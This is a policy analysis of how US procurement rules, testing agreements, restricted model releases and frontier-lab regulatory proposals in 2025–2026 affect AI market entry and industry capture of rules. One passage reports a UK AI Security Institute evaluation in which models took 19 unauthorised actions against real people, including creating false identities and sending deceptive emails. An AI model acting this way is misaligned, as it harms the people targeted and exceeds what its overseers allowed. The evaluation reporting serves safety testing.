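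Most of the improvement in 2025 therefore came from clearing the old backlog. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto that job. It also stopped trying to eliminate all risk in the final review and focused on whether agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves. Some of the time savings may have reduced security, which the published results do not measure.

The number of approved services has nevertheless grown quickly. FedRAMP's July 2026 test of its contact details covered 662 certified services, nearly twice the total of late 2024. Will reports that almost 100 more products had started the 20x process by November. But the number of services is a weak measure of entry, because it can rise when existing vendors certify more products. A better measure would compare the number of companies making their first federal sale with the number that wanted to make one.

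Some of the data needed for that comparison is missing. FedRAMP admits that it cannot yet properly show how widely agencies use the services approved in the pilots. FedRAMP (2026) also records that its marketplace stopped displaying reuse figures in July. Outsiders can now see who has a certificate, but they find it harder to tell whose certificate brings in customers, and they need to know that to judge whether the benefit is valuable.

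FedRAMP plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Established providers will then have to qualify under the new rules, so newcomers should not face a test that their older competitors never had to pass. But after most commenters objected to a quick switch to machine-readable security files, FedRAMP gave existing providers more time and reduced what most of them had to convert.

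### Priority for AI, and slower change in clearances

FedRAMP published criteria for a priority AI route in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to its priority list on September 2. Being on the list was an advantage because, according to FedRAMP, the second 20x pilot accepted only companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services on the priority list, and a few kinds of critically needed tools. An AI start-up outside those groups had to wait until the general path opened at the end of August 2026.

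This exclusive benefit was temporary, but it gave well-known AI products a head start of several months, which could matter if agencies build their work around the first assistant they adopt. However, Perplexity, an AI search company much smaller than Google or Microsoft, was the first to win a Class C certificate under the full rules. Its certificate allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its product. ChatGPT still had a pilot certificate at that level, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at the level below. Perplexity's success shows that the new path is open to challengers, but the company was already worth billions of dollars, so its success doesn't show that a company with 30 employees could do the same.

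Changes to facility clearances have been more modest. Since late 2020, Small Business Administration rules have let a joint venture win a contract that requires a clearance if the partner doing the classified work already has one. But if the classified work is central to the contract, the small company leading the venture must hold the clearance itself. The rule helps a small AI company supply an unclassified part of a larger project, but not take over the classified part. No reform like 20x has removed the need for a sponsor, and there are no comparable public counts of newcomers to judge the effect.

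Clearances are also harder than cloud certificates to extend to more companies. Agencies can reject a certified cloud service without having revealed anything to its provider, but a cleared company may see secrets that the government cannot take back, so officials have good reason to limit clearances to companies that need them. They could still make that need easier to establish, for example by sponsoring several small firms for an early competition instead of only the eventual winner.

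### Who holds AI agreements, and how one developer lost access

In July 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month, GSA arranged for federal agencies to buy AI assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $1 or less per agency for a limited period. The low prices may have been a good deal for taxpayers, but they created an obstacle that reforming the approval process can't remove. A small company that needs federal revenue can't match the prices of a large developer that can afford to give its product away to gain users.

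These agreements support the objection's first premise, that access has market value, since developers were willing to give up revenue to get it. They are weaker evidence that approval rules kept competitors out, because the four developers were among the makers of the most capable models. The government might have chosen them even if every company had held a clearance and a FedRAMP certificate.

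The government can also take access away. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Defense Department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". This label is normally used to keep suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage out of sensitive military systems. It can also force other defence contractors to stop using the supplier's products in their military work.

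Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems one day after the action against Anthropic. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, believes OpenAI learned from Anthropic's treatment. The timing makes this plausible but does not show what OpenAI would have agreed to otherwise. Sam Altman said OpenAI's contract contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. The Center also links the dispute to the export controls the government later placed on Anthropic's models. The administration was still defending the label in federal court that summer.

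The dispute suggests that procurement preferences do not always protect incumbents. Anthropic was one of the best-established AI suppliers to the government, yet it lost access while insisting on limits to the use of its models. Another large developer gained the immediate advantage, so the field did not become more open. If officials can withdraw a benefit for reasons unrelated to its published criteria, developers may learn to please the officials instead of meeting the criteria. Proposals to tie federal contracts to a new AI standards body would carry the same risk unless the law restricted the grounds for withdrawal.

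Approval and purchase remain separate decisions, and some of Anthropic's products were going through FedRAMP certification in November 2026. The company could also afford a long court case because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A start-up that had spent two years and most of its money qualifying for federal work might not survive the same treatment, and its investors could reasonably count that risk among the costs of entering the market.

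## Who has received privileged access to AI models and government testing

FedRAMP publishes its requirements and lists the services it has approved. The arrangements that give companies early government testing, threat information or restricted AI models are newer and less transparent. The table compares four of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing office in the US Commerce Department. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

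| | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI testing agreements | Project Glasswing | June 2026 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Forum, by an unpublished procedure | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Anthropic, reportedly with government approval since July 2026 | The National Security Agency's director decides which models count; officials and developers choose partners |
| Published criteria | Three | None | General priorities, plus unspecified security requirements | None; the benchmark is classified |
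| Who is in | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | About 200 organisations | Developers that submit closed models, and chosen partners |
| Who is out | All other developers, including SpaceX (xAI's owner) and Nvidia | Meta, as of June 2026, and most small developers | Everyone else | Open-weight models, and organisations not chosen as partners |
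| Main gain | Information about threats | Tests and feedback before release | Use of a model that finds security flaws | Early access for partners |
| Appeal | None published | None published | None published | The order creates no enforceable right |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, which includes publishing guidelines for evaluating risks, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

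Only the second criterion concerns safety. A careful developer of small models would fail the first, though there is some reason for this because the Forum deals with dangers that appear at the frontier. The funding commitment could deter a start-up with only 18 months of cash. The Forum does not publish the amount, so outsiders can't tell how serious this obstacle is.

The main exclusive benefit of belonging to the Frontier Model Forum is an information-sharing agreement that all members had signed by March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around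 a model's safeguards), security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. A company outside the Forum may have to discover on its own an attack that six competitors already know how to block.

That advantage is real, but it is also the easiest to share. Sending a jailbreak warning to a seventh developer takes almost no effort, though each new recipient makes a leak more likely. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership. As of September 2026, the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page showed no announcement that the trial had started or that any member had joined since Amazon and Meta.

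This does not show that the Forum turned anyone away. It publishes no list of applications or refusals, and SpaceX and Nvidia may never have wanted to join. Companies outside the Forum can also form their own groups. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that more than 30 companies joined a security alliance led by Nvidia in July 2026.

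### Testing agreements with CAISI

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models, according to its parent agency, NIST. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model is capable of, and some testing can take place on classified systems. Developers gain tests they could not run alone, because they lack the government's secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, but they do not get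 a certificate to show customers.

CAISI has published no rule for deciding which developers qualify. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions only that "leading AI companies" take part voluntarily. NIST says its AI Consortium, a separate research group, is open to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. So NIST can write an open admission rule, but joint research is much easier to open up than secret tests by a small staff.

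Meta's case suggests that places in the programme were not always scarce. In June 2026 the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). If an agreement gave a company a large commercial advantage, Meta would probably have known this and sought one sooner. A start-up might value government testing more because it has less reputation to rely on, but no start-up is known to have applied and been refused.

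Without published criteria, a rejected developer would have to trust the judgement of CAISI's staff. That became harder in November 2026, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) stated that staff at the office, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to the White House.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Glasswing to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Most of these partners use AI models instead of building them, and they do not promise to test or delay models of their own. Glasswing therefore provides an exclusive benefit but is not a safety coalition in the full sense.

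Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The second group of partners added industries that the first had covered poorly, such as power, water and healthcare. Every new partner must meet security requirements, which the announcement does not describe.

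This rule favours large organisations, because a young software company with 10,000 customers cannot meet it however secure its offices are. But the rule has a safety rationale, since fixing the most widely used software first protects the most people. The objection to exclusive benefits is stronger when the partner sells security services, because the model also helps it win customers from competitors.

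The first partners benefited substantially, finding more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Anthropic narrowed the gap between partners and others a little by releasing a security product based on its public models and by offering its flaw-finding tools to trusted security teams on request. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's 200 partners would make up 0.1% of them.

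Anthropic lost some control over the list that summer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that the government had begun using a new programme, Gold Eagle, to approve the partners for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Government approval might make it harder for Anthropic to favour its business allies, but applicants may have to persuade both Anthropic and the government, and neither has published a way to appeal.

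### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

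The 30 days therefore come before release to the chosen partners, not necessarily before release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can keep their head start. It also cites lawyers at A&O Shearman, who advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. If that advice is sound, a company with a Washington office has an advantage unrelated to safety.

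An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, question whether CAISI could have kept up, citing a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had been reviewed, officials would have had an average of six models to examine at once under 90-day reviews, compared with two under 30-day reviews. The shorter period makes it more practical to admit additional developers, but gives testers less time with each model.

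In August the administration completed the voluntary framework that the order called for and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. It did not publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret on September 10.

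Some of the rulebook's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that one person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. The developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. This restriction burdens companies in the scheme, while developers of open-weight models appear to avoid it.

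Officials consult smaller companies as well as the giants, and the group varies. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that an early briefing on the planned order included Reflection AI, a much smaller developer. Six companies signed a separate White House accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, though the accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

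### Two restricted releases

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that another company, which it does not identify, had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. If that company was a competitor, it might have been trying to raise a rival's costs, but it could equally have been responsibly reporting a real danger.

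The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, so the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for a limited release. It described the partners as organisations whose participation it had "shared with the government", while PYMNTS describes them as approved by the White House. Only approval would have given officials a veto over individual customers. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

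### Is this licensing in practice?

Trump's order explicitly states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. Critics on both left and right think a licensing system has emerged anyway. The Center for American Progress argues that a series of steps together created one, though no single step did. It worries that a president could secretly delay one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

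For 19 days, Anthropic was much like a company without a licence, because it could not offer two of its models to the public until officials were satisfied. The comparison fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI agreed to a government request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a developer that expects punishment for refusing may treat a request as an order. The Brennan Center notes that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections after the 30 days, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

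Defenders reply that the danger was real. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents in their operations. He also argued that the latest models' abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). His testimony supports having a review process, but it also suggests that officials had time to create one before they needed it.

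Tests after the restrictions ended strengthened the defenders' case. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by a version of GPT-5.6. These included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary users might not see the same behaviour. The tests show that the models could be dangerous, but not that the loophole reported in June was serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

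Both restrictions were also short. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the order, acknowledged that choosing trusted partners would let officials pick winners and losers, but thought the security gains justified this. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) goes further in arguing that review should be compulsory. It calls hacking ability a good basis for a legal threshold because testers can check whether a model exploits a given flaw.

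The reply about short delays is persuasive about how much harm the two restrictions did, but less persuasive about the system, because officials who can end a restriction after 19 days without explaining their criteria can also keep the next one for a year. An objective test does not help a developer much if the threshold is secret. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce in court. Other laws still apply, and a federal judge ruled against the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic, but a lawsuit takes far longer than a model stays at the frontier.

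"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to Anthropic in June, but it is too strong for the whole industry. Developers of open-weight models could still release them without asking officials for permission, and nobody has shown that officials refused permission to a new developer of closed models.

### Have rival AI developers lost business?

The documented restrictions fell on two of the strongest incumbents. Anthropic could not sell two models for 19 days, and OpenAI could not fully launch one for 12 days. Their competitors may have gained customers, but there are no public figures for sales lost or gained. These events are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that leading developers use safety rules to protect themselves, but they do not rule out such protection in future.

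Glasswing did little to stop other leading developers from catching up. In May, about a month after Glasswing began, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. A developer does not need access to a competitor's model to build its own. It might still lose business customers who got used to the model they tried first or signed contracts for it, but no published evidence shows that this happened.

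Smaller developers have a more plausible complaint about the unpublished framework. Nolan reports that they fear buyers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and also that companies working with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one. Buyers who care about safety may not distinguish between a model that failed a test and one that could not be submitted for testing. Websites similarly dropped small vendors after the GDPR.

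The framework could also have the opposite effect, because open-weight developers avoid the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes experts who expect this to help Chinese companies in particular, since many of the best open models are Chinese. Both the fears and the expected benefits are predictions. Neither Nolan nor Axios gives an example of a developer that lost a contract for being outside the framework, or estimates how many buyers look for government approval.

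### Security companies, banks and other users

Firms in other markets have more reason to complain about restricted models, because they need to use the models and cannot build their own. Suppose two security companies examine the same software for a potential customer, and the one with Mythos wins a three-year contract because it finds 30 serious flaws while the other finds ten. The losing company has lost that customer for three years, even if it gets the model two months later. No security company has published evidence of such a loss.

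Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June did not fully end that advantage, because the public model restricted work on software flaws, the work a security company would most want it for. The advantage alone does not settle whether Glasswing breaks antitrust law.

For a bank or hospital, the bigger danger is an attack it could have prevented. Meserole warned that small, poorly funded organisations are especially exposed because AI makes it cheaper to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. The June order directs officials to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to security tools and, where appropriate, frontier models, but it sets no target for how many should get access. An outsider gets some protection when a Glasswing partner repairs software that both use, so a bank without Mythos is not necessarily worse off than it was before April.

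Start-ups that build products on frontier models face a different problem, which is uncertainty about access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". This uncertainty can discourage investment even if officials never reject anyone, but Pincus's remark doesn't show how much investment it has discouraged.

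Anthropic admitted partners in two groups about two months apart, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing how many new customers each group's security companies won between April and June. This would be fairer than comparing partners with everyone else, because both groups eventually qualified. However, Anthropic chose the second group partly to cover different industries, so researchers would have to compare companies that sell similar services. They would also need a list of organisations that applied and were refused, with dates and reasons.

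## How far AI companies shape the rules that would apply to them

Several of the companies with privileged testing access also campaign for particular safety rules. Their leaders publish essays about the rules they want, so their preferences are easy to document. It is much harder to show that officials adopted a rule because a company wanted it, and that the public lost as a result.

### What policy experts described in 2024

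Wei and colleagues conducted the main interview study of capture in AI policy, with 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

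The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. The table gives the six most common answers.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Publishing voluntary safety policies before legislators have drafted any rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
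| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that depends on company computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |

Agenda-setting is the form of influence most relevant to the charge that incumbents shape the criteria. A company can publish a safety policy that legislators later use as a starting point, without asking for any particular clause. Some experts worried that Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling its models, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House that year, were having this effect. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law because it would avoid new compliance spending while its competitors had to catch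 up.

A company's published safety policy can serve as a template for a binding rule, but the company can also use it to argue against regulation. One think-tank leader described companies sharing selected examples of responsible conduct to suggest that government had less need to act.

These counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it worked. Wei and colleagues chose people for their expertise, partly through referrals, so the sample was not random. The list may also have prompted some answers. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about its purpose will often disagree about whether a rule goes against the public interest.

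Some of the examples are suggestive at most. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to the Senate majority leader had joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum. Microsoft might have had a second seat because it was one of the largest companies in the field, and attending a forum does not mean a company will get a favourable law.

Only three of the study's interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect market competition, and in two of them the expert was doubtful. One said developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's stock market debut shows. The other expert thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, but that depends on how compliance costs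 compare with computing costs.

### What companies have asked for

Lobbying totals show how active the industry is. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. But US disclosure forms require lobbyists to name only the bills they worked on, not whether they supported or opposed them. A company's public positions are better evidence of what it wants, though Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive of it in private.

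Large developers have often opposed safety rules. According to the congressional staffer in the study, trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. In the EU, companies tried to raise the computing threshold for counting a model as advanced, so that fewer models would qualify. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill aimed at the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it.

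If these companies had expected SB 1047's protection from newcomers to be worth more than the bill would cost them, they would have had a reason to support it. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the bill also placed duties on computing providers. Google is one of these providers, so it had another reason to object.

A young firm with good connections can evidently seek special treatment just as an incumbent can. Two of the experts brought up Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O had previously been a senior French official. He lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

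Since 2025 some leading developers have asked for more regulation. Amodei lists three state transparency laws that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois. In 2026 the company began urging states to go further, telling WIRED that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that part of it is "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models and to strengthen CAISI, with which the company has had a testing agreement since 2024.

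OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents that testing and the White House commitments as building blocks for future rules. This is agenda-setting much as the experts described it. Companies that joined the voluntary arrangements would start with experience that later applicants lack. OpenAI also has a good safety argument, since federal testers can use classified intelligence.

### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

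Within about five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a system of outside oversight. All three proposals mainly target the small group of frontier models, but they differ on who would set the criteria.

Amodei compares his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

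The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would impose duties only on developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, protect their models from theft and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. A government agency would review the thresholds at least once a year, taking advice from industry, academics and civil society.

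Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body that would set and regularly update the capability benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier-class. Industry would provide most of the money. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted a majority of the board to be independent.

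Altman's plan is the least detailed. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a forum that would set standards and make AI technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would take part. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance because developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

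| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would set the criteria | A federal agency, with outside advice | An industry-funded body under federal oversight, at first consulting frontier developers | An international forum of governments, experts and others |
| Who would have to comply | Large developers, judged by computing and by revenue or research spending | Any developer whose model meets the capability benchmarks | Nations and companies that want access through the forum |
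| Penalty for failing or refusing | Fines or a blocked release | None at first, but later exclusion from the US market | Loss of access to the technology |

The differences matter most to an unusually efficient newcomer. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year, spends $400 million on research and builds a model as capable as the best on the market. Under Anthropic's framework, the start-up would have no new duties, however dangerous the model was. Under Hassabis's plan, it would immediately count as a frontier developer and might need to pass the tests before selling the model in the United States. The plan's exemption for models below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", would not cover it.

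Anthropic's framework would cover a company that spent $1.2 billion a year on research and trained a mediocre model with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Hassabis's would not. Exempting small companies makes entry easier but can leave a dangerous model untested. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold might then make sense. Such a threshold could end the exemption for a start-up with a dangerous model.

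Anthropic's combination of thresholds partly addresses Ball's warning that a fixed threshold will later cover smaller firms. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10²⁵ operations, but small ones would still fall below the revenue and spending limits. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million. WIRED responds that a handful of promising start-ups might, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. A well-funded newcomer could also pass the spending limit before it had any revenue.

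How Altman's plan would affect newcomers depends on rules that the forum has not yet written. Axios interprets the plan as using access to frontier models and markets to make companies comply. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models could not operate without access to those models, and one that trains its own model might still lose customers in every participating country. Because companies that don't comply could lose this access, the plan has the strongest exclusive benefit of the three, although Altman presents the forum as a way to spread AI's benefits beyond a few companies.

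Each plan also gives existing developers some chance to influence the tests. Anthropic warns that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. FedRAMP, where companies choose their own assessors, carries a similar risk. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Hassabis would let frontier developers help design the early tests, so later entrants could face tests that their competitors helped write. He wants the body to eventually create its own tests and keep them secret from developers.

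The record of FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Hassabis takes as his model, suggests that a similar body for AI might be too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a former enforcement chief thought FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consulting firm identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved a warning label in the first year FINRA could apply one, but FINRA labelled none. The firm advises lawyers who bring or defend securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

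Hassabis also expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. Any organisation could earn it by building a sufficiently capable model, which is fairer than reserving it for existing members. But the title would reward capability, so a developer that stayed below the frontier for safety reasons would not receive it.

### The antitrust exemption

Developers have also asked for protection from antitrust law, and their requests have grown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allowed. Stan reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

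In between, in July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that would exempt AI developers when they share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

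The companies themselves went further, approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

That charge applies differently to the two exemptions. Sharing warnings about attacks doesn't limit anyone's output, and it harms outsiders only if members refuse to pass the warnings on. An agreed slowdown does limit output, but it does little to protect its signatories from competitors if it binds only them. Suppose the leaders are 12 months ahead of a challenger and stop for six months. If the challenger keeps working at the same pace, their lead falls to six months.

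One such challenger is the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model Kahn described in July 2026 as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown would protect incumbents from challengers if the government imposed the same pace on everyone, or if the participants also agreed to deny outsiders computing power. Even without excluding anyone, the participants might profit by spending less on competing while customers waited longer for better models. That would be a cartel's gain and would warrant legal scrutiny, but it is a different harm from a barrier to entry.

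Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. They also propose a way to structure safety talks, so they object to the exemption, not to all discussion between developers. Miller, who works at a corporate law firm, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

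Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks the main danger to competition in AI comes from suppliers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, he worries that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze AI developers. He would not say whether four or five major developers were enough, but he considered the apparently falling cost of building a competitive model a good sign. If he is right, an exemption for developers might hinder new entrants less than its critics fear, but it would do nothing about the suppliers.

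The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer was that these competitors need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several recommended the Justice Department's business review letters. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

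Another expert thought that asking agencies to weigh safety against lost competition would conflict with *Professional Engineers* and require the agencies to go beyond their expertise. That expert still preferred guidance to a law, because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. At least one respondent was willing to accept an exemption.

The panel's reasoning is useful, but it is weak as a poll because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts itself and published seven answers without names or a total count. Still, the experts' preferred solution is close to what Anthropic originally requested. It may also be achievable, since the two federal antitrust agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to ProMarket.

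The episode shows that companies can put an idea on the agenda without getting officials to agree to it. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver also shows that incumbents do not always want the same thing.

### Whether incumbents' support shows capture

Critics often treat a company's support for a rule as proof that the rule serves the company. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* then claimed in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

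David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue US driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

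Anthropic's thresholds support that reply for small companies, because a developer below them would pay nothing. This counts against the criticism that the rules would keep out start-ups, but it does not address Karpf's complaint that the rules would favour Anthropic over other large developers.

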